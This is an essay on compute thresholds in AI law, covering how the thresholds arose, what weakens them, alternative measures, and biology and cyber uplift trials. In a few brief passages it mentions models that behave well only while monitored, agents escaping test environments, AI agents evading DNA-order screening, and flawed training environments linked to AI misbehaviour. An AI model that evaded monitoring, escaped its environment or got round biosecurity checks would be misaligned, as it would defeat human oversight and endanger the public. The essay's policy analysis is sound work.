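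In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple and much wider definition, under which any project meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to AI safety. They find that safety researchers often talk as though this definition were false. If Silva and Oduro had used it, most of the papers they classed as ethics would have counted as safety, and the field would have looked far less technical.

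The sorting is fairly reliable. A second language model agreed with the first on 98% of decisions to keep or drop a paper, though they agreed less on whether safety or ethics was a paper's main concern. One of the researchers then reviewed 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96. Abstracts can still mislead, because a paper may discuss race or a real hospital only in its later pages.

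Hardly any of these papers are about the rules, which is a bigger problem for the causal claim. Only 21 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about policy and governance, and 11 about tests for dangerous capabilities. People argued for compute thresholds in law journals, think-tank reports and company documents, none of which Silva and Oduro collected.

The boom in safety conference papers also came too late to have caused the choice of compute thresholds. About 85% of the papers date from 2024 and 2025, after President Biden's order had settled on 10^26 operations and the EU compromise on 10^25. More likely, the success of ChatGPT encouraged both the papers and the thresholds.

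### Where the two figures came from

The documented history of the thresholds is better evidence. The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested 10^26 in a footnote before the executive order adopted it. The White House may not have taken the number from the footnote, since both could reflect earlier conversations or a shared wish for a round number above the training compute of every existing model.

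Later drafters copied the executive order's compute thresholds. California's SB 1047 used the same ones, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes. SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois kept the figure, and a California State Senate press release describes New York's law as building on SB 53. An early choice by a few people may therefore have shaped laws in several states, and this is the strongest evidence the critics have.

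But some of those few people came from economics and law rather than computer science, mathematics or philosophy. The white paper's 24 authors included Anton Korinek, an economist, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, one of the fullest defences of the idea, appeared in a law journal. Many of the lawyers belonged to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, so membership of that community may explain the proposals better than professional training does.

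The origin of the European figure is less clear. It entered the AI Act through the compromise of December 2023. Members of the field certainly advised the Commission later, but that is little evidence of who chose the figure in 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, co-written by Lennart Heim, who had already defended thresholds as a first filter.

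### Why legislators and companies might want a number

Legislators had reasons of their own to like a threshold that companies can calculate in advance and that leaves start-ups alone.

In the drafting of SB 1047, the wish for a clear threshold that spared small firms conflicted with the wish to catch every dangerous model. An amendment dropped the clause that covered smaller models with similar capabilities and added the $100 million cost test. In his commentary *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this a big change that severely weakened the bill.

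If the drafting had mainly followed safety researchers' ideas, the capabilities clause would probably have survived, because it was closer to their concerns. The revenue test in SB 53 was a similar concession to small firms.

Federal officials may simply have wanted to make sure that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta talked to the government about their plans. Dean Ball describes this as the basic intention of Biden's order in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. On that reading, the 10^26 threshold was a way to single out four companies without naming them. Ball considered it adequate for that temporary purpose, but not for rules that impose real costs.

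Another explanation is that AI companies steered lawmakers towards rules that the companies could easily measure and already partly followed. Company employees helped write the 2023 white paper, and the California State Senate says that SB 53 turns companies' voluntary commitments into law. But companies have disagreed about compute. In July 2024 the Canadian developer Cohere published *The Limits of Thresholds*, which cited growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the same summer.

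The argument has since moved to where the compute threshold should be set, a question that doesn't require a theory about how mathematicians think. On 30 November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his concern that it could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge.

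These explanations are compatible with a modest version of the critics' claim. Legislators wanted something simple and narrow, and the AI safety field could offer a numerical threshold. It remains unclear what others would have offered them instead.

### What other authors proposed

The closest thing to a comparison is between the AI Now Institute's April 2023 brief, which recommended that the EU cover general-purpose models without a compute threshold, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, published three months later. Both proposed rules for developers, but they differed on which models to cover and which harms to look for, as the critics' account predicts.

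Technical training does not explain the difference. Timnit Gebru, who supported the AI Now brief, is a computer scientist, and so are Narayanan and Kapoor. The groups' different fears explain it better. A threshold that excludes small models is a sensible starting point for people who worry about a new weapon or a loss of control, but it is of little use to people who worry about discrimination.

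Some leading sociotechnical scholars have accepted thresholds in a supporting role. Alondra Nelson, co-author of the 2023 editorial in *Science*, convened the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study, which said that thresholds could "help identify, delineate, and filter models", as quoted in Transformer. Drafters with a different background might therefore have kept the threshold and added duties that the frontier laws lack.

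### Dissent and change inside the field

The focus on FLOP also has critics inside the AI industry. In June 2026, Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, argued over it with Yo Shavit, one of the white paper's 24 authors. Achiam has a technical background himself. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a Chinese news report on his departure from the company that July, he specialised in safe exploration, which means letting a system learn by trial and error without doing damage. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and later led its Mission Alignment team, which worked to keep the company's work in line with its stated aim of benefiting humanity.

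Achiam is not unusual in having doubts. Epoch AI, a research group as quantitative as any in the field, warns in *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* that total training compute could become an increasingly poor guide to capability. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements and found them divided over what role compute thresholds should play. They mostly agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds, which suggests that they did not regard the matter as purely technical.

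Some safety researchers have taken up sociotechnical work themselves. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer et al., 2025) has 14 authors, including Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, both known for technical work on AI safety. The agenda grew out of conversations at events in 2023, mainly a workshop in Berkeley, between people whose groups usually worked apart. Its 15 proposals include studying AI accidents in their social setting and requiring feedback from a wide range of people before anyone deploys a powerful system. Curtis and colleagues also warn against "democracy washing" and want public deliberation to have real control over decisions.

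The research agenda excludes proposals that involve no novel research, and gives creating new public institutions and changing how companies are structured as examples. This is a reasonable filter for a research agenda but would be a poor one for a law, because a benefits office may need a working appeals system more than it needs a discovery. The exclusion seems a more convincing example of how a field's habits can narrow its proposals than the choice of 10^26 as a compute threshold.

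Navaie (2026) writes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety depends on how people develop, test and deploy a system within institutions. He proposes eight principles for documenting safety claims so that reviewers, funders, oversight bodies and affected communities can inspect and contest them. In a pilot, he read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers coded by one person are very weak evidence, though even the upper end of his margin of error would put the share of papers citing such a check at only 28%. His principles cover the research record behind a claim, so they would help a claimants' group question a developer's evidence but would not help it stop an office from using the model badly.

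### Judging a proposal by its authors

Even if the critics were right about every step, that would not show that the resulting rules are bad. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the *genetic fallacy*. If officials had picked 10^26 at random, someone would still have to check whether models above that line are more dangerous than models below it. An impact assessment designed by the people it is meant to protect needs testing just as much, because it may protect nobody.

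An author's background is more useful as a guide to what a proposal may have left out. For example, researchers found the error in the health-care program that used cost as a measure of illness only when they compared its scores with how sick the patients were. Researchers in a field where fewer than one paper in 100 draws on a deployed system will seldom encounter mistakes like that. Before voting on a draft from such a field, a legislator has good reason to show it to people who run hospitals and benefits offices, and to patients and claimants.

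The same reasoning applies to the critics. Only about 2% of the ethics papers study a model's internals, and fewer than 4% involve attacking a model. Drafters from that field might have written excellent rules for AI in hiring but omitted models that behave well only when their developer is monitoring them, or agents that escape a test environment and hack another company.

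## Whether training compute still identifies the most dangerous models

Compute thresholds are useful only if the most dangerous models tend to exceed them. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that lawmakers had little evidence that they do. She ran the research lab at Cohere at the time, and the company published its own doubts about thresholds the same month. She was hardly a neutral party, but she based most of her argument on published results that anyone can check.

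Hooker points out that researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models, and that the laws predict particular abilities poorly. Coding ability has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. A legislator who wanted to put a threshold just below the point where models start to help bioweapon makers would need to forecast a particular ability, which is the kind of forecast researchers are worst at. Hooker found no explanation in any of the policies for why the threshold was set where it was.

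Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, which had 180 billion parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score by a model with no more than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as training 180 billion parameters on about 670 billion tokens, so a small model can take as much compute to train as a large one. These models also fell below the EU threshold, so their rankings are little evidence about the models that frontier laws cover.

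Her example from biology is better. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By 2024 a model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded it sixfold, with no clear sign that it was more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also have avoided the threshold simply by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

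### Better methods and better data

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so the compute needed for a given ability falls. If it falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that first took C operations will need this many after t years:

C ÷ r^t

With r = 3, the training compute needed for an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP falls to 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. It drops below the EU threshold of 10^25 about five weeks later.

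Until recently, a factor of three per year was close to the consensus. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly three to four, including a guess by Dario Amodei and the finding in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed had halved about every eight months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about three from the falling prices of open models. But in February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of ten, counting improvements made after pre-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At ten, the ability in the example reaches the EU threshold in one year instead of two.

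Other estimates are further apart. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates only 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures the least compute that any later model needed to match an existing one.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time for an ability to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
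|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 4.9 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months |

The catch-up rate matters most for a threshold, because a small developer will use every available shortcut, including better data and the outputs of stronger models. It is also the noisiest rate to measure. Epoch AI warns that lines fitted through a handful of models have sometimes implied improvements of 30,000-fold a year. None of these estimates directly measures a dangerous ability.

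One finding in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, favours the thresholds. The paper tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Individual innovations explained less than a hundredfold gain in small training runs. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as runs grow. For example, replacing an older network design with the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in a run of 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 26 in a run of 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds at the frontier, small developers gain less from each advance than large ones do. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold.

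### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers train models further on tasks such as coding problems by rewarding good results. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that thresholds count only pre-training compute, but that advice is less sound now than it was then.

The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. It discusses pretraining loss, which is measured before reinforcement learning begins and shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's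 article. A limit on pretraining loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Counting all training compute does not fully solve the problem. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

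Pre-training has since become important again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses almost three years apart, but that OpenAI's later models improved a great deal. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This faster decline does not necessarily restore the link between training compute and capability, since better data and methods also lower the loss.

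Reinforcement learning can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of AI misbehaviour. Two models could have the same FLOP count even if only one was trained in a flawed environment.

### Thinking longer, copying and combining

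OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was far better at competition mathematics than GPT-4o, largely because it reasoned at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and that o1-mini probably took less than 10^25. On these estimates, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover GPT-4o but not o1-mini.

Inference compute also helps when a user can afford many attempts. If a model finds a working attack on a program in 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The user can run each attack to see whether it works. These attempts don't change the model's training compute, but they cost money and a cloud company might notice them.

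Distillation also reduces training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the larger model that taught it, with about 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would produce a student trained with 6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. The ratio may not hold for frontier models, and a developer still has to train the teacher, which should then be tested. But if another company buys access to the teacher and distils it, the student may lack the teacher's safeguards, and under the EU guidelines the teacher's compute does not count toward the student's total.

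DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, combined several of these methods to keep its compute low. It builds on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model of the same size would have taken about 6 × 10^25. A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, by Erben and colleagues, cites an estimate that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute. On that estimate, R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, less than half the EU threshold, yet it rivalled OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. Mistral Large, a less capable model, took 1.1 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's rough estimate, just above the threshold.

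Nobody has documented a 2026 model as fully as this. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared details of how it divided its compute.

The last mechanism is combining a model with other models, tools or data. Hooker notes that companies often pass a request through several models in sequence, or give one model search tools and a long document to read. A user could put sensitive biological data into the prompt of a model that never saw it in training. When several models are used together, each may be below the threshold, and the laws do not generally require anyone to add up their training compute.

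### Too many models above the line

As training runs grow, more ordinary models exceed a fixed threshold, even as efficient models stay below it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms.

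In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Kumar and Manning (2025) used a different method. They projected how much computing the world will devote to AI, with a median growth rate of about fourfold a year, and divided it among large and small models in the proportions of recent years. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models (median 165) will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 (median 81) will exceed 10^26.

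Epoch AI's list has 33 models at or above 10^25, plus 22 that Epoch cannot rule out. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so it cannot show whether the projection for 2026 came true. It also counts base models but not every later version, and a regulator may have to deal with those too.

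Kumar and Manning caution that their figures are not a forecast of how many models the EU will regulate, since some developers will not offer their models there. The American laws also put most duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Even so, a few dozen European officials could not examine 165 models closely, and many of those models will be weaker than a new one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

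### What goes into the total

Regulators also have to agree on which computation to count. Erben and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, would start with all computation that directly contributes to changing the deployed model's parameters, then allow specific exclusions. Heim therefore now supports a wider count than he and Koessler recommended in 2024.

Synthetic data is the hardest item to count. In "self-play", a model generates its own practice material by competing against itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the computation may then look like inference even though its purpose is training. A law that excludes this computation will miss much of what made the model capable. Including it requires a rule for data that several models share, or that a developer generated two years earlier for another purpose.

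Failed runs contribute to the final model's ability by teaching researchers what works, but they do not alter its parameters. The EU leaves them out of its compute count, which makes sense for measuring one model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the total compute companies use to improve AI, and for that purpose it is safer to count too much than too little.

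Continual learning increases a model's total training compute over time. A model that starts at 8 × 10^25 FLOP and receives weekly updates of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would become a frontier model after 40 weeks under American definitions, which count later modifications, even though it may not have changed noticeably that week. Erben and colleagues expect any fixed definition to encourage designs that comply with its wording but avoid its purpose.

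### What defenders still have

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept much of this criticism because they want to use compute only as a first filter. Even *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls it imprecise.

Erben and colleagues distinguish between using a threshold to give regulators an early look at new capabilities and using it to catch every model that reaches a certain ability. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold can no longer catch every such model. It remains much more useful for an early look, as long as new dangers appear first in the largest training runs.

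So far, new abilities have mostly appeared first in models from the largest developers, though these were not always the models trained with the most compute. OpenAI previewed o1 four months before DeepSeek released R1, and in September 2026 the top three models on Epoch AI's capability index all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. But o3 outscored GPT-4.5 despite weaker pre-training, and GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor. This record is at least as strong a reason to monitor the companies as to monitor their largest training runs, so it supports the company-level triggers that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour.

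Discovering a dangerous ability early is also less useful if others can soon reproduce it. If training efficiency improves tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, regulators who find such an ability in a 10^26 model have about a year before somebody can reproduce it below the EU threshold. That would be enough time to fix a lot of software, but probably not to prepare every hospital.

Defenders also say that governments can revise the thresholds. In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to review its threshold twice a year and to raise it to 10^26, because 10^25 would cover too many older models. A year later the threshold was still 10^25. Revision is difficult partly because the reasons for it conflict. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, while a shortage of inspectors and society's growing ability to cope with a given model are reasons to raise it.

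The best remaining argument for compute thresholds is that compute gives the earliest warning. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will cross the threshold.

### A moving line or a different measure

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. She suggests examining the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index that includes more than compute. If developers released 2,000 models in a year, 100 to 200 would be examined. Erben and colleagues would target the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

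A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run comes closer to that number. Kumar and Manning expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. With Grok 3 as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25, and only six of the 25 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure would exceed it. GPT-4o and R1 would not be among them. But a developer could not tell whether the law applied to it without knowing the size of its rivals' runs. One very large run could also suddenly exempt every other developer, so Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the general trend instead of a single model.

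Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which multiplies the number of training operations by the gain in the efficiency of training methods since a base year. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with methods five times as efficient would count as 10^26 FLOP. This addresses the right problem, but a regulator would first have to choose among estimates of the yearly gain that range from 1.6 to 60 times.

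In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure, pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models' loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects better data and algorithms. Mowshowitz welcomed the idea but noted that models from different companies are hard to compare, because scores depend on how each company splits text into tokens and on the data it uses. Kaplan raised more serious objections. He argued that a limit on loss would miss reinforcement learning and encourage companies to do more of it, and that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

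A capability index measures the finished model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how to build one by placing models and tests on a single scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests in this way. A single score can still hide differences in specific skills that matter to a regulator. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September 2026 with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but on software engineering, which is probably more relevant to hacking, Fable led 167 to 164.

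| Measure | When a regulator can have it | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Before training | Efficiency gains; catches older models |
| Tenth of the largest run | Before training, if rivals disclose theirs | Efficient smaller models |
| Effective compute | Before training, as an estimate | Depends on a disputed efficiency factor |
| Pretraining loss | After pre-training | Reinforcement learning and inference |
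| Capability index | After training | Specific dangerous abilities |

A regulator could use these measures in sequence, starting with compute, but would still miss an efficient model whose developer never had to notify anyone. To catch such models, the regulator would need to run cheap tests on some models below the threshold, perhaps those that score highest on public benchmarks.

### The missing data

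Public data cannot show conclusively how well training compute tracks danger. One reason is that many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it for some models from their benchmark scores. These estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and using them to test whether compute predicts capability would be circular, because they are based on the assumption that it does.

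Developers would have to disclose how much compute they used for each model, divided into pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* made a start in September 2026 by reporting how the company allocates its compute. Erben and colleagues also suggest that regulators fund ablation studies, in which researchers retrain a model without one of its improvements to measure how much that improvement contributed.

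Somebody would then have to give models above and below the threshold the same tests for dangerous abilities, with the same tools and inference budget. The most useful results would be the share of dangerous models below the threshold and the delay between each ability appearing above it and appearing below it. If 19 of 20 models that could plan a serious cyberattack were above 10^26 operations, and the other appeared two years after the first of them, the threshold would still identify the most dangerous models. If eight of the 20 were below it, and the first of those eight appeared within three months of the first model above it, regulators would need another way to choose which models to test.

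## What capability tests show about harm in the world

Even when regulators pick the right models to test, the results show only that a model can do a task under test conditions. For misuse to hurt anyone, the ability must also help someone who has the means and the will to cause harm, and that person must get past existing defences.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
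| Exam questions and practice networks | The model can do the task | Whether a person could make use of the ability |
| Trials of people with and without a model | People gain from the model on the tasks in the trial | Whether anyone with the means and intent would gain |
| Forecasts | What informed people expect attackers to try and achieve | Whether they are right |
| Reports of real attacks | Somebody had the ability, the means and the intent, and often that a defence failed | How many attacks went unnoticed, and often which model the attacker used |

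### Novices in a laboratory

The most careful work on whether using a model helps people comes from biology. Models overtook human experts on written questions some time ago. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), leading models score around 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used set of questions about fixing failed experiments, while experts score about 22%.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems of this kind to people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Some could use several leading models from 2025 as well as the internet, while others had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models often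 did better on their own than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help they could have. But everyone worked at a computer, and only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, conducted in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the techniques involved. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of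 DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff gave participants goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Too few people finished for this result to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. More sensitive measures favoured the models. In the group with access to the models, 68.8% kept their cells alive as required, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate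 a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025 but does little to rule out a moderate one.

The participants' records suggest why the laboratory results were so much worse than the written ones. When people asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not recognise such a mistake. Some of the work was also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

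A real attacker could do worse or better than these volunteers. An attacker would have to obtain the building, equipment and materials that the researchers supplied, but might be more resourceful than the volunteers with models, 40% of whom never uploaded a photograph of their work to ask what had gone wrong. Models have also improved since. In reflections published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors points out that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The co-author suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests in between can be trusted. That schedule works only if the developer can still tighten the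 model's safeguards, which rules out models with published weights.

The trial was also limited to novices. A model might help a trained biologist more, because a biologist can spot its errors, but this is harder to test because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that AI agents have outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and at evading the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders. The evasion result is unusual because it provides evidence about a defence as well as about the agents' abilities.

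### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Nobody can run a trial to find out how many people would release a virus, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 "superforecasters" with good prediction records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate what the laboratory trial implied. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent had expected 27% of the trial participants with AI models to finish the core tasks, while the median virologist had expected 40%.

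The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% afterwards. When asked to imagine a future trial in which models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they put the risk at 0.7%.

A fivefold gain in skill therefore only about doubled the estimated risk. One way to get that result is to attribute 0.1 percentage points of the original 0.3% to novices like those in the trial, and the other 0.2 to laboratory accidents and skilled attackers. Multiplying only the novices' part by five gives 0.2 + (5 × 0.1), or 0.7%. The forecasters may have reasoned differently. They had also just badly mispredicted the trial itself, which was easier to predict than an outbreak.

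Engineers in other industries have better methods for estimating the probability of harm. In 1975, a study of American nuclear reactors broke a catastrophic accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on how to do the same for AI, partly because a general-purpose model can fail or be useful to an attacker in far more ways than anyone can list. The EU's code of practice tells companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, so a company can follow the code and still have no agreed way to turn a test score into a probability of harm.

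### Compared with what?

An alarming test result can reflect little marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. If 60% of people produce a workable plan with a model and 58% do so with a search engine, the model has added two percentage points.

Amazon researchers made the comparison for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They recruited people with a little scientific training to write attack plans. Some used a model from the start, some had only ordinary internet search, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used what. The instructions in the model-assisted plans were sometimes rated equal to an expert's,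 but the study confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons. Testing the model's answers alone would have made the risk from the other weapons look greater than this comparison did. The study could not show whether anybody could have carried out the plans, because participants only wrote them.

A test's result depends on the baseline used for comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, uses a different one. It describes a small trial of whether the company's model Beam gave a novice more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning to reconstruct a virus. The trial involved no laboratory work, its result was not statistically significant, and the company treated it as only one piece of evidence.

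Comparing a new model with an existing one makes sense for a single release, because people would still have the old model if the new one were withheld. Over many releases, though, this comparison can hide a large increase in risk. If each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release looks very serious, but after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed (1.1^10). A regulator would do well to also compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with a search engine in 2022.

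Likewise, the harm the benefits office's model adds is the difference between its mistakes and those caseworkers already make. A model that wrongly flags 5% of foreign-language claims could be an improvement if caseworkers wrongly flag 8%, but the office would have to measure both to know.

### Hacking tests and real attacks

In cybersecurity, researchers can compare test results with a record of actual attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. Its hardest tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must complete a long sequence of steps. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described a significant improvement on these multi-step attacks. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range called "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling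 Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that models are not penalized for setting off alarms. This matters a great deal when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and nobody is watching, the attacker will almost certainly get in eventually. If a defender notices half of the failed attempts and shuts the attacker out for good, the attacker's chance of ever getting in falls to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.35), or 46%. The 50% detection rate is invented, and the real rate can't be measured on a range with no defenders.

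Reports of real attacks provide some of the missing evidence. In May 2026, Google announced the first case it had found of attackers using a "zero-day" exploit (one for a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped to develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular system administration tool, and a criminal group planned to use it on a large scale. Google told the maker, which issued a fix. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors had probably hindered them. The group had the ability and the intent to attack, but seems to have failed because of both good defence and its own mistakes.

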